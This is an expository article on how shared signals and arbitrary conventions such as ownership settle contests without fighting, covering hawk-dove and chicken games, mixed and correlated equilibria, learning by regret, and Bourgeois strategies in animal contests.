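# Shared signals and arbitrary conventions that settle contests without fighting

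## The contest and why rivals end up fighting

In biology and game theory, a contest is a meeting between two parties who want the same thing when only one can have it. For example, two stags want one territory, or two drivers reach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends at the same moment. Often a fight would do more harm than the thing is worth. Both would then do better if one gave way, but each wants the other to do it. A signal that both can see, such as a traffic light, can settle who gives way, and so can a difference unrelated to strength or need, such as who got there first. The theory of such signals and differences comes partly from economics and partly from evolutionary biology.

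Biologists began studying these contests because they were puzzled that animals often fight with restraint. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers together but hold off when a rival turns away and exposes its flank. The usual explanation in the early 1970s was that all-out fighting would harm the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) objected that natural selection works mainly on individuals, and they set out to show that restraint could benefit the individual animal. They simulated contests among five fixed styles of fighting. When nearly every animal fought on until it won or was seriously injured, a rare animal that ran at the first sign of danger gained an average of 19.5 points per contest, while the fighters lost an average of 19.5.

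A simpler version with only two choices, called the hawk-dove game, has since become standard. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) set out its payoffs in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*.

### The payoffs

Let V be the value of the prize to whoever wins it, and C the loss to whoever is defeated in a fight over it. Suppose V = 4 and C = 6, in units that could be dollars or offspring.

Each party either holds firm or yields. If one holds firm and the other yields, the first gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold firm, they fight. They are equally matched, so each is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 6, an average of −1. If both yield, Maynard Smith and Parker assume that the parties settle the matter quickly and that each has an equal chance of the prize, which is worth 2 on average. People often call this outcome "sharing", though the prize need not be divided. The table gives A's payoff and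 then B's.

| | B holds firm | B yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds firm | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

This has the structure of chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The outcomes rank in the same order in both games. Holding firm against a rival who yields is best (4), followed by both yielding (2), yielding alone (0) and both holding firm (−1).

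The ranking depends on C being larger than V. If the prize V is 8 and C is still 6, a fight is worth +1 on average to each side. Yielding to a firm rival is worth 0, so each side does best to hold firm whatever the other does, and Maynard Smith and Parker conclude that such animals will always escalate. No signal could keep them apart, since whichever had to yield would gain by fighting instead. The best policy also depends on what a loser keeps by retreating. Maynard Smith and Price had scored winning at 60, serious injury at −100 and an unhurt retreat at 0. They noted that if retreat were also scored at −100, all-out fighting would become the best policy. They were thinking of a species whose members fight only once in their lives, with all their breeding depending on the result.

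The two parties are rivals over who gets the prize, but they share an interest in avoiding a fight. People find this combination surprisingly hard to see. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar of nuclear strategy who had known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side but had thought they were separable. After reading the book, he saw that they could be parts of one structure.

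### Two peaceful outcomes, and nothing to choose between them

The usual tool for predicting behaviour in such a game is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash (1950) introduced in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Two of the table's four cells are equilibria, the ones in which one rival holds firm and the other yields. If A holds firm and B yields, A would drop from 4 to 2 by yielding, and B would drop from 0 to −1 by holding firm, so neither wants to switch. The same is true if B holds firm and A yields. If both hold firm, either would do better to yield (0 instead of −1). If both yield, each gets 2, which is the best outcome that treats the two alike, but either would do better to hold firm (4 instead of 2).

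That leaves two peaceful equilibria, one favouring each side. Both sides prefer either one to a fight but disagree about which it should be.

The economist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason to study equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to act differently, so the prediction would fail. This argument leaves only one possible prediction when a game has a single equilibrium, but when there are several, it gives no way to choose among them.

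John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten spent years looking for a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Because A and B have identical payoffs, such a rule must treat them alike. It therefore cannot pick either peaceful equilibrium, since each treats A and B differently.

### When each decides alone

A third equilibrium treats the players alike. In this mixed equilibrium, each player chooses at random, independently of the other, with probabilities such that neither gains by changing their own.

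Suppose B holds firm with probability p. If A holds firm, A gets −1 with probability p and 4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 5p. If A yields, A gets 0 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which averages 2 − 2p. When one of these is larger, A will simply make that move every time. A is willing to randomize only when they are equal:

4 − 5p = 2 − 2p, so p = 2/3.

The same reasoning applies to B. The equilibrium is for each to hold firm two times in three, since neither can then do better by changing. For any V smaller than C, the equilibrium probability of holding firm is V/C, as Maynard Smith and Parker show.

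Both sides hold firm in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of meetings, so nearly half of meetings end in a fight. Exactly one side yields in another 4/9, and both yield in the remaining 1/9. Someone gets the prize of 4 at every meeting, but in the 4/9 that end in a fight, the loser also loses 6. This lowers the average joint payoff by 8/3, from 4 to 4/3, or only 2/3 each. A party who always yielded against such a rival would also average 2/3, so being ready to fight brings no gain over yielding.

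Rivals do better on average when fights are more harmful, because they fight less often. When C is 40, each party holds firm only one time in ten, so they fight once in a hundred meetings and average 1.8 each. When C is 5, they fight in 64% of meetings and average 0.4. The waste is greatest when the harm from a fight is only slightly greater than the value of the prize.

Few people, and presumably even fewer stags, deliberately randomize before a confrontation, but the equilibrium does not require it. *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) quotes another interpretation from Nash's doctoral thesis: nobody has to understand the game, as long as the participants gather experience of what pays, and the mixed strategy then describes average behaviour in a population. Nash did not publish that part at the time, and biologists arrived at much the same picture some twenty-five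 years later. In this example, if 80% of a population holds firm, holding firm has an average payoff of 0 and yielding 0.4, so yielding spreads. If only half hold firm, the averages are 1.5 for holding firm and 1 for yielding, so holding firm spreads. The population settles with two-thirds holding firm. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that this can happen in two ways: every animal sometimes holds firm and sometimes yields, or a fixed two-thirds always hold firm and the rest always yield.

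The average payoff in the mixed equilibrium depends on details of the model, and the version above is fairly favorable. The payoff is lower if the prize goes unclaimed when both parties yield, as in Myerson's game of rival claimants. With the prize still worth 4 and a fight still worth −1 to each side, each side now claims four times in five and the average payoff falls to 0.

Real quarrels also drag on. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson models two people disputing a $20 bill when each minute of arguing costs each of them $1. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each has about a 4.8% chance of giving up in any given minute. The argument lasts 9.76 minutes on average, so each person's expected cost equals their expected winnings, and together they spend an average of nearly $20 deciding who gets the bill.

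One objection is that the two-choice game forces each party to commit before seeing what the other does, whereas animals can usually see. In the richer simulation by Maynard Smith and Price, the successful strategy was retaliation, which means displaying and fighting dangerously only if the rival does so first. Retaliators seldom fight seriously among themselves, and they need no signal or custom to avoid it. But retaliation helps only when a party can see escalation coming and respond before the harm is done, which drivers at a blind junction cannot do. Retaliation also doesn't determine who gets the prize. When two rivals can only outwait each other, Maynard Smith and Price found that no fixed waiting time is stable, and the result is a contest of random length like the one over the $20 bill.

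### Conventions and focal points

People seldom face these situations as strangers with no history, and philosophers have long called what they bring with them conventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), David Hume gave the first systematic account. For Hume, a convention is a way of acting that each person follows because doing so is in their interest when the others follow it too. His example is two men rowing a boat who fall into a common stroke without ever having agreed on one. In 1969 David Lewis put this into the language of game theory, defining a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. It lasts because nobody has reason to depart from it while the others conform. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well.

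Contests fit Lewis's definition badly because he requires everyone who conforms to want the others to conform too. Both rowers want that, but the loser of a contest does not. Suppose the rule is that whoever already has the thing holds firm and the newcomer yields. The newcomer who yields gets 0, would get 2 if the other side broke the rule and yielded as well, and keeps to the rule only because fighting is worse. The economist Robert Sugden, who makes this argument, still counts such rules as conventions in the broader sense of a regular way of acting that each follows because the others do, where some other regularity would have served. The broader sense is more useful for contests, though Lewis's condition captures a real difference between them and rowing.

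Schelling asked how people settle on one equilibrium when there are several. His answer was the focal point, an equilibrium that players converge on because something in their surroundings or shared history draws attention to it. In Myerson's illustration, a group of strangers in a circle wear name tags, and each writes down one name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200; otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in, puts a shiny crown on one player's head and leaves. The crown doesn't change the payoffs, but everyone will probably write that player's name because they expect the others to.

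The crown works only because it points to an equilibrium. If each player instead earned $100 every time anybody wrote that player's name, everyone would write their own, and a crown of any size would make no difference.

The same idea explains a puzzle that Myerson takes from Kaushik Basu. A passenger who is visiting a city for a day steps out of a taxi on an empty street, owing $20. The puzzle is why she pays. The driver might fight her for the money, but he could equally threaten a pedestrian who never rode with him. The ride is over, so the value of the money and what each side would lose in a fight are the same in both cases, which makes the two confrontations the same game. Yet nearly everyone would expect the passenger to pay and the pedestrian to refuse. This would be hard to explain for people who care only about money if the game had one equilibrium. It has several, and the ride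 leads both parties to the one in which the driver wins.

### Separate dice, one coin, or a standing difference

Rivals who want to avoid wasting the prize can do three different things, which are easy to confuse because chance plays a part in two of them.

Rivals can randomize separately, as in the mixed equilibrium. This requires no communication or shared history, so parties with nothing in common tend to end up doing it. In the example, they fight in 4 meetings out of 9 and each gets an average payoff of 2/3.

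They can toss a coin that both can see each time they meet. If it lands heads, A holds firm and B yields, and if it lands tails, they swap roles. They never fight, and each gets 4 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 2. That is three times what separate dice give, and the same as if both had yielded. Unlike with mutual yielding, neither can gain by departing from the arrangement alone. On heads, B expects A to hold firm, so yielding gives B 0 and fighting gives −1. A expects B to yield, so holding firm gives A 4 and yielding gives only 2. Robert Aumann called a pattern of linked signals that each party does best to obey if the other obeys a correlated equilibrium.

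The gain comes from using one shared toss instead of two separate ones, and it also appears in games with less conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 for missing each other. When they randomize separately, they average 2/3 each because they often end up in different places. When one shared toss picks the restaurant, they average 3/2 each.

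The parties can also use a difference that already exists between them. For example, whoever arrived first holds firm and the latecomer yields. This also prevents fighting, but it brings back the quarrel over which rule to have. With a fair coin, A expects 2 whether heads or tails wins, so A has no reason to care which it is. But the first to arrive would prefer a rule that favours first arrivals, and the latecomer would prefer the opposite. How much this matters depends on whether the parties change places. If each is first about half the time, each averages 2 over many meetings, as with the coin. If the difference never changes, as with skin colour, one party gets 4 at every meeting and the other gets 0.

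## Correlated equilibrium: when a shared signal is worth obeying

The coin toss works because the loser has no reason to ignore it. Aumann (1974) generalized this idea in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. He asked what happens when players base their choices on events outside the game, including ones whose odds they might disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Forges and Ray (2024), in a review with the same title, trace the name "correlated equilibrium" to a 1974 paper by Rosenthal.

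Correlated equilibrium is easiest to picture with a referee, who picks a pair of actions at random, using odds that both players know, and tells each player only their own action. The players are free to do something else. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain on average by disobeying while the other obeys.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote this as a set of inequalities. Let P(j, k) be the probability that the referee picks action j for A and action k for B, and let u(j, k) be A's payoff from that pair. For every action j that A might hear, and every other action q that A could take instead:

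Σₖ P(j, k) × [u(j, k) − u(q, k)] ≥ 0

B has a matching set of inequalities. When A hears j, the chance that B has heard k is P(j, k) divided by the total probability of j. Given these probabilities, j must give A an average payoff at least as high as q does. Multiplying through by the total probability of j gives the inequality above. These inequalities are the obedience conditions, and a game with two players and two actions has four of them.

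In Aumann's 1974 version, the players see evidence instead of hearing instructions. A player might learn whether a certain event happened and then decide what to do. Aumann later showed that the two versions allow the same patterns of play.

All the conditions are linear in the probabilities, so the set of correlated equilibria is a polytope, a flat-sided solid in the space of possible probabilities. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can therefore easily find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff or the fewest fights. Nash equilibria are the special case in which the two players' signals are independent, so each P(j, k) is one player's probability multiplied by the other's. That requirement isn't linear, which makes the set of Nash equilibria much harder to work with.

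### Chicken with private signals

Aumann illustrated the definition with a version of chicken that differs from the hawk-dove numbers in one important way.

| | B holds firm | B yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds firm | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| A yields | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Here the players do best jointly when both yield. That outcome is worth 12 in total, against 9 when only one yields.

In the mixed equilibrium, where the players randomize independently, each holds firm one time in three. They crash in 1/9 of meetings, both yield in 4/9, and each player's average payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67.

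Suppose the players use a public coin instead, with heads meaning that A holds firm and B yields, and tails the reverse. Both obey, because the player told to yield gets 2 instead of 0 and the other gets 7 instead of 6. Each still averages only 4.5, which is less than they get with no signal. The coin prevents every crash, but it also prevents both players from yielding, an outcome worth 12 in total that occurs in nearly half of meetings when they use separate dice.

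Private signals can do better than both. Suppose the referee draws one of three cards at random. Card 1 means A holds firm and B yields, card 2 means both yield, and card 3 means B holds firm and A yields. A learns only whether the card is card 1, and B learns only whether it is card 3.

If A learns that it is card 1, B must be about to yield, so A gets 7 by holding firm and 6 by yielding. If A learns that it is some other card, cards 2 and 3 are equally likely. Yielding then gives A 6 or 2, an average of 4, and holding firm gives 7 or 0, an average of 3.5. A therefore obeys the signal in both cases, and so does B, by symmetry. Each averages (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5. No public lottery over the three Nash equilibria can give both players 5, since the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff gives them 4.67 each.

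The players have to be kept partly ignorant. If both could see that the card was card 2, each would hold firm to get 7 instead of 6, and they would crash. Each is willing to yield only because the other might hold firm.

How often can the referee ask both to yield? Let x be the probability that both yield, y the probability of each one-sided outcome, and z the probability of a crash, so that x + 2y + z = 1. The obedience conditions are:

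- On hearing "yield": 6x + 2y ≥ 7x, so x ≤ 2y.
- On hearing "hold firm": 7y ≥ 6y + 2z, so y ≥ 2z.

Each player's average payoff is 6x + 9y. Crashes add nothing to it, so the best odds have z = 0, and the first condition then limits x to 1/2. The best odds are 1/2 for both yielding and 1/4 for each one-sided outcome, which gives each player an average of 5.25. Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017), in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, reach the same answer after working out every symmetric correlated equilibrium of the game.

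At those odds, a player who hears "yield" is indifferent. The rival will yield with probability 2/3, so yielding and holding firm both average 14/3. If the player suspects that the rival is even slightly more likely to yield than that, holding firm becomes the better choice. A careful referee would accept an average slightly below 5.25 to make obeying strictly better, as the three-card version does.

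The same inequalities allow signals that make things worse. Suppose the referee never tells both players to yield, and tells both to hold firm one time in five. The rest of the time, the referee tells one to hold firm and the other to yield, choosing each player equally often for the firm role. A player who hears "hold firm" thinks the rival will yield with probability 2/3, and averages 14/3 either way. A player who hears "yield" knows that the rival will hold firm, and gets 2 by yielding instead of 0 for holding firm. Both are willing to obey, although they crash nearly twice as often as they would with separate dice and average only 3.6.

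In the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 6, by contrast, no signal can do better than a plain coin, because the pair gets 4 in total whether one yields or both do. A referee using private signals could ask both to yield up to one time in five, but each would still average 2. Separate dice do badly here because they lead to fights, and the meetings where both yield bring no extra gain to make up for them. A traffic light is the best kind of signal when the parties gain nothing extra from both yielding, but it can be worse than no signal when they do.

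### Who will accept losing

So far both sides have been equally likely to win a fight. Suppose instead that a party would win with probability p. A public signal has gone against it, so it expects the rival to hold firm. Yielding pays 0. Fighting pays V with probability p and costs C otherwise. The party yields only if fighting is worth no more than 0:

pV ≤ (1 − p)C, which is the same as p ≤ C/(V + C).

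With V = 4 and C = 6, the limit on p is 0.6. An evenly matched party (p = 0.5) loses 1 on average by fighting, so it yields. At p = 0.6, its expected gain and expected loss from fighting are both 2.4, so it does equally well by fighting or yielding. At p = 0.7, it gains 1 on average by fighting, so it ignores the signal.

A coin toss can go against either side, so both sides have to meet the condition. Their chances of winning add up to 1, so if one side's chance can't be above 0.6, the other's can't be below 0.4. An arbitrary signal can work only within this range, which widens as fights become more harmful.

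| Value of the prize (V) | Cost of losing a fight (C) | Highest chance of winning at which a party still yields | Range of strengths within which a coin can settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 56% | 44% to 56% |
| 4 | 6 | 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 4 | 12 | 75% | 25% to 75% |
| 4 | 40 | 91% | 9% to 91% |

If a fight would be ruinous, even a party that would win nine times out of ten does better to yield when a coin toss goes against it. Both parties do better to obey the coin only when they are nearly evenly matched if the harm from fighting just slightly exceeds the value of the prize.

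Outside the band, the stronger side gets the prize whatever the signal. If A would win 70% of fights, then with V = 4 and C = 6, A does better by holding firm whatever B does. B would lose 3 on average by fighting, so B yields, and this outcome is the game's only correlated equilibrium.

If V is greater than C, the limit drops below one half. When the prize is worth 8 and C is 6, it is 43%. At least one side in any pairing has an even chance or better of winning, so at least one side would refuse to yield, and no coin can keep equals from fighting. Equals might still want a coin, since a fair one that both obeyed would give them 4 each on average instead of 1. But the game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Aumann makes the same point with a prisoner's dilemma in which a shared coin would raise both players' payoffs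 from 2, the reward for mutual cooperation, to 3. Obeying the coin isn't an equilibrium, because the player assigned to cooperate always gains by refusing.

Private signals are harder to get parties to obey, because a party told to yield might be able to take the prize unopposed. Between equals with V = 4 and C = 6, it will yield only if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that its rival was told to hold firm. In the mixed equilibrium, each side also holds firm with probability 2/3, which leaves the other just willing to yield.

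Each party decides whether to obey the signal based on what it believes p, V and C to be. Two evenly matched rivals who each think they would win 70% of fights will both ignore the coin.

### Rational players without a referee

In a correlated equilibrium, neither player can gain by disobeying the signal if the other obeys it. That doesn't explain why either should expect the other to obey. Forges and Ray report that most people in laboratory experiments do follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to establish why. Aumann's 1987 paper gives a theoretical answer that doesn't involve a mediator.

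Aumann objected that the usual defence of Nash equilibrium is circular. A plays their part only if they believe B will play theirs, and B does so only if they believe A will. He called this "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He started instead from the Bayesian view that a rational person can assign a probability to anything uncertain, including what another rational person will do.

He imagined a list of all the possible states of the world. Each state is a complete description that includes what every player does in it. Each player has some private information that narrows down which state is the real one, and each knows their own action. He then made two assumptions:

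1. In every state, each player takes the action with the highest expected payoff given what they know. Since this holds in every possible state, it is also common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.
2. Before getting any private information, all the players put the same probabilities on the states. This is the common prior assumption.

It follows that the overall pattern of play must be a correlated equilibrium. In every state where A holds firm, holding firm was the best choice given A's information. Averaged across all those states, holding firm must therefore do at least as well as yielding, which is the obedience condition for the instruction "hold firm". The same reasoning covers yielding, and it covers B. The common prior matters because it allows a single set of probabilities to describe both players' averages. Conversely, every correlated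 equilibrium can arise among rational players with suitable information.

In this view, each player makes a definite choice for their own reasons rather than tossing a coin, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about that choice. Two drivers who have read the same highway code and glanced at the road are already receiving linked signals.

However, Aumann's theorem doesn't select a single equilibrium. In the chicken example, it is consistent with the 5.25 pattern, the 3.6 pattern and the patterns in which one side always wins. It rules out a great deal in some games, but it doesn't determine who gives way.

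The more serious objection is to the common prior. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, on which Aumann builds, derives each person's probabilities from their own preferences and doesn't require two people's probabilities to agree. Aumann acknowledges that the common prior is the one part of his model that doesn't follow from the Bayesian approach. He defends it by contrasting probabilities with tastes. You can sensibly ask an expert for probabilities, but not what your tastes should be, and people criticize each other for wishful thinking. On this view, two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any disagreement between them must come from different information.

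Without the assumption that players share a prior, correlated equilibrium rules out very little. Aumann gives the example of a game in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. If the players may hold different priors, there is an equilibrium in which each expects to gain 3, although they can't both be right. He also shows that if no action in a two-player game is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), different priors allow an equilibrium in which each player expects a payoff as close as you like to their highest in the game. In the chicken example, both players can expect nearly 7. Each is almost certain that the other will yield, so both hold firm and crash, though each reasoned soundly from their own beliefs.

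Rivals in a contest often have different expectations about the same event, as when each believes that the local custom favours them. Aumann's framework can accommodate disagreement that comes from different experience, but only if each rival takes into account that the other might have had that experience. If they simply started out with different beliefs, his theorem doesn't apply.

Nau and McCardle (1990) partly answer the objection. They start from the principle that rational people don't leave themselves open to arbitrage, meaning a combination of bets that guarantees someone else a profit, and extend it to the players as a group. This also leads to correlated equilibrium, and it lets them prove a weakened form of the common prior instead of assuming it. The result will persuade people who accept that the group as a whole should avoid such losses, which is a stronger requirement than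 each member avoiding them.

### Learning from regret

Players who meet repeatedly can get close to a correlated equilibrium with much less reasoning. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997), each player forecasts the rival's next move and plays the best reply to the forecast. The forecasts need to be calibrated, which for a weather forecaster would mean that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Over time, the frequencies of the different action pairs approach the set of correlated equilibria.

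The reason resembles Aumann's proof. Whenever A held firm, it was because the forecast made holding firm the best reply. On average, the forecasts matched what B did, so holding firm was also the best reply to B's actual moves in those rounds, taken together. This is the same obedience condition, with observed frequencies in place of the referee's odds.

Each player can make calibrated forecasts alone, whatever the other does, provided that the forecasts include some randomness. But not every plausible learning rule leads to a correlated equilibrium. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each player chooses the best reply to the rival's overall record so far. Foster and Vohra show that in a three-action game devised by Lloyd Shapley, play under this rule cycles forever and never gets near a correlated equilibrium.

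Regret matching, the procedure Hart and Mas-Colell introduce in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, uses no forecasts. A player looks back at every round in which they took the same action as last time and works out how much more each other action would have earned in those rounds, with the rival's moves unchanged. If no other action would have earned more, they repeat their last one. Otherwise, they switch to a better action with a probability proportional to its average gain.

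Suppose A has played ten rounds of the 6/7/2/0 game and yielded in six of them, including the last. B also yielded in five of those six. If A had held firm in all six, it would have gained 1 point in each of those five rounds and lost 2 points in the other, a net gain of 3, or 0.3 per round played. A now switches to holding firm with probability 0.3 divided by a fixed large number, which is 1.5% if that number is 20. If B had yielded in only four of the six, the gain of 4 would have cancelled the loss of 4, and A would have kept yielding.

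That break-even point of four to two is the condition x ≤ 2y from the referee's odds. A player's regret measures how much past play has violated an obedience condition, and Hart and Mas-Colell prove that all regrets fade to zero exactly when the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. If every player uses Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, both happen with probability one. Their paper *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a similar result for players who know only their own possible actions and the payoffs they have received so far, and not how many others are in the game or what the others want.

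Simpler learning methods don't always reach correlated equilibrium, though people sometimes credit them with it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that ordinary no-regret learning, in which a player compares their record with what one fixed action would have earned throughout, reaches only the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria. In these, each player would rather commit to the referee's choice before hearing it than act alone, but may want to disobey afterwards. Forges and Ray give a three-action game in which committing gives each player an average payoff of 4 and acting alone gives at most 8/3. After hearing the referee's choice, one of the players would want to disobey in two cases out of three. The game's only correlated equilibrium has a payoff of 3.

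The distinction disappears when each player has only two actions. A player who yields can only regret not holding firm, and vice versa, so the two comparisons give the same number. The simpler methods are therefore good enough for a plain contest. The distinction returns if the rivals have a third option, such as waiting.

None of this produces a rule about who gives way. The results concern the share of past rounds and apply to players who keep meeting, not to two strangers at a bridge, who have no record to learn from. Even players with a record are linked only through it and decide independently within each round, so they can still crash as long as both are switching between actions. The set they approach also includes the 3.6 pattern and the mixed equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer crashes than separate dice.

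The frequencies also need not settle down. Hart and Mas-Colell note that under regret matching, the frequencies either converge to a Nash equilibrium without randomization or keep leaving the set of correlated equilibria, however close they stay to it. In chicken, the first possibility means that one player always holds firm and the other always yields. The rules favour neither player, so which one ends up yielding presumably depends on accidents in the early rounds.

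### Unfair signals are just as stable

The obedience conditions don't depend on how often each side wins. Suppose A and B play the 6/7/2/0 game with a public coin that lands in A's favor 99 times in 100. When it does, B gets 2 by yielding and 0 by fighting, as with a fair coin, so B yields. B averages 4.5 with the fair coin but only 2.05 with the biased one, while A averages 6.95 with the biased coin.

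B would even prefer to have no signal, since rolling separate dice gives each player 4.67 on average. But B can't bring that about alone, because if B starts holding firm at random while A keeps following the coin, they crash more often. With the hawk-dove payoffs, B would obey even a coin that always favoured A and left B with nothing.

Learning doesn't correct this either. Foster and Vohra prove that in almost every game, any correlated equilibrium can be reached by some pair of calibrated forecasting rules. Two players can learn to follow the biased coin as well as the fair one, and in either case their forecasts will be accurate and their replies the best available. Which equilibrium a population reaches therefore depends on something other than obedience, such as its history or what its members happen to notice.

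B has some leverage only before the toss. If the two are still negotiating over which coin to use, B can reasonably refuse one that lands for A 99 times in 100, because B would do better playing without a coin. Once they are using it and it has landed for A, B is choosing between payoffs of 2 and 0.

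## Models of ownership and other arbitrary differences

Two strangers who want the same parking space can usually see which of them got there first. Maynard Smith and Parker asked whether a difference like that could settle a contest the way a coin toss would. They used the term "uncorrelated asymmetry" for a difference that affects neither the contestants' fighting ability nor how much each would gain from the prize.

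They doubted that any real difference is perfectly uncorrelated. An animal that reaches a territory first has probably learned a little about it by the time a rival arrives. They studied the pure case anyway because it answers the objection that owners have too small an advantage to explain why intruders retreat. If a difference that gives no advantage can settle a contest, the size of the owner's advantage doesn't matter.

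### Holding firm only as the owner

Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its contests and the intruder in the other half, and both animals always know which is which. A strategy can then depend on the role. Hawks always hold firm and Doves always yield. Animals that play the strategy biologists later named Bourgeois hold firm as owners and yield as intruders, and those that play anti-Bourgeois do the reverse.

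With V = 4 and C = 6, the average payoffs to the strategy on the left against the one at the top are:

| | Hawk | Dove | Bourgeois | Anti-Bourgeois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Anti-Bourgeois | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

For example, a Hawk that meets a Bourgeois animal gets 4 without a fight when the Hawk is the owner. When the Hawk is the intruder, they fight and it averages −1. Its overall average is 1.5.

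A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does better against itself than any rare alternative does against it. If an alternative does equally well against it, the strategy must do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. Bourgeois meets the first condition because, in a Bourgeois population, Bourgeois animals average 2 and no other strategy in the table gets more than 1.5.

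The mixed equilibrium, in which every animal holds firm two times in three, is no longer stable. Every strategy has an average payoff of 2/3 in such a population, so a few Bourgeois animals do as well as the rest. But Bourgeois animals average 2 against each other, while an animal that randomizes averages only 1.33 against them, so Bourgeois spreads.

As with a coin, all of this requires a fight to cost more than the prize is worth.

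The model also assumes that every animal gets a turn as owner. Alan Grafen's 1987 objection concerns animals that never do.

### The mirror-image rule

Anti-Bourgeois passes the same test. In an anti-Bourgeois population, anti-Bourgeois animals have an average payoff of 2, Hawks 1.5, Doves 1 and Bourgeois animals 0.5. In a population of only Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois animals, the more common type does better and takes over. The payoffs do not make respect for owners more likely than the opposite rule.

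Many biologists nevertheless regard anti-Bourgeois as paradoxical, and they rarely if ever see it in nature. The early explanation was that possession would keep changing hands. An owner gives up its territory to an intruder and becomes an intruder itself, so it can return and take the territory back, and so on forever. If moving in lowers an animal's fitness each time, the pair loses that amount at every meeting, whereas two Bourgeois animals lose nothing.

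This argument, known as infinite regress, is weaker than it looks. An owner could refuse to yield, but the intruder expects to win and will hold firm, so refusing means a fight worth −1 on average. The rule wastes effort, but neither animal gains by abandoning it alone. In later models, where the same two animals can meet repeatedly, Bourgeois becomes the only stable convention when another meeting is likely enough and fights are costly enough. These thresholds depend on the costs of taking over and giving up a site. Otherwise, anti-Bourgeois can survive despite the waste.

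A better explanation may be that real owners usually do have a slight advantage. Suppose that a territory is worth 5 to its owner, which already knows where the food is, and 3 to an intruder. In a population that ignores ownership and holds firm two times in three, animals average 0.67 per contest. A rare Bourgeois animal averages 0.92 and a rare anti-Bourgeois animal 0.42, so only Bourgeois can spread. This holds however small the difference in value. Maynard Smith and Parker proved the equivalent result for contests that rivals settle by outwaiting each other.

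If anti-Bourgeois were established, it would survive even with these values. An owner who held firm would have to fight and would lose 0.5 on average, so yielding would still be better. The owner's advantage affects which rule a population is likely to reach, but it doesn't necessarily make the other rule unstable.

Maynard Smith and Parker called a rule "paradoxical" if it makes the better fighter yield to the weaker one. Such a rule can also be stable, provided that the better fighter's chance of winning is below C/(V + C), which is 60% here. The same limit applies to obeying a coin toss. Maynard Smith and Parker thought paradoxical rules unlikely in nature because a population that starts out ignoring the difference in fighting ability is more likely to end up with the common-sense rule.

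### Why randomizing disappears

In 1980 Reinhard Selten proved that no evolutionarily stable strategy can involve randomizing if the two contestants always have different roles and both know their own. *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions* (Herrmann and Skyrms, 2025) cites this result to illustrate how much a small difference between players can matter.

Suppose that every animal holds firm two times in three, whether it is the owner or the intruder. A mutant that always holds firm as owner but behaves like the others as intruder does as well as they do, because holding firm and yielding do equally well against this population.

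In a contest without roles, such a mutant would do worse as it became more common, because it would meet others like itself more often. Here, owners meet only intruders, and a mutant intruder behaves like any other. The mutant therefore never does worse than the original strategy, so the original isn't stable. As more owners hold firm every time, intruders do better by always yielding, which moves the population towards Bourgeois.

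In a stable strategy, each role must therefore have one action that is strictly better than the other. These are the obedience conditions of a correlated equilibrium, with the role as the signal. The owner corresponds to the player who wins the coin toss, and the intruder to the player who loses it. Each animal is the owner half the time, so the signal has the same odds as a fair coin, but nobody has to toss a coin or be trusted to report the result.

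Ownership, like the coin, is a public signal, so it can't serve as a private instruction to both sides to yield. As a result, respecting ownership in Aumann's version of chicken, though stable, is slightly worse for both players than randomizing separately.

### When both sides think they own it

Ownership is often unclear. A bird leaves its nest to feed, and another bird finds the nest empty and settles in. When the first bird returns, each has some reason to think it is the owner, and two Bourgeois animals that both think so will fight.

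Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished uncertainty about how two contestants differ from uncertainty about who would win. Rams could settle contests by horn length even if longer horns gave no advantage, as long as both rams could tell whose were longer. If both rams sometimes thought their own horns were longer, they would still get into fights, even if horn length predicted the winner well.

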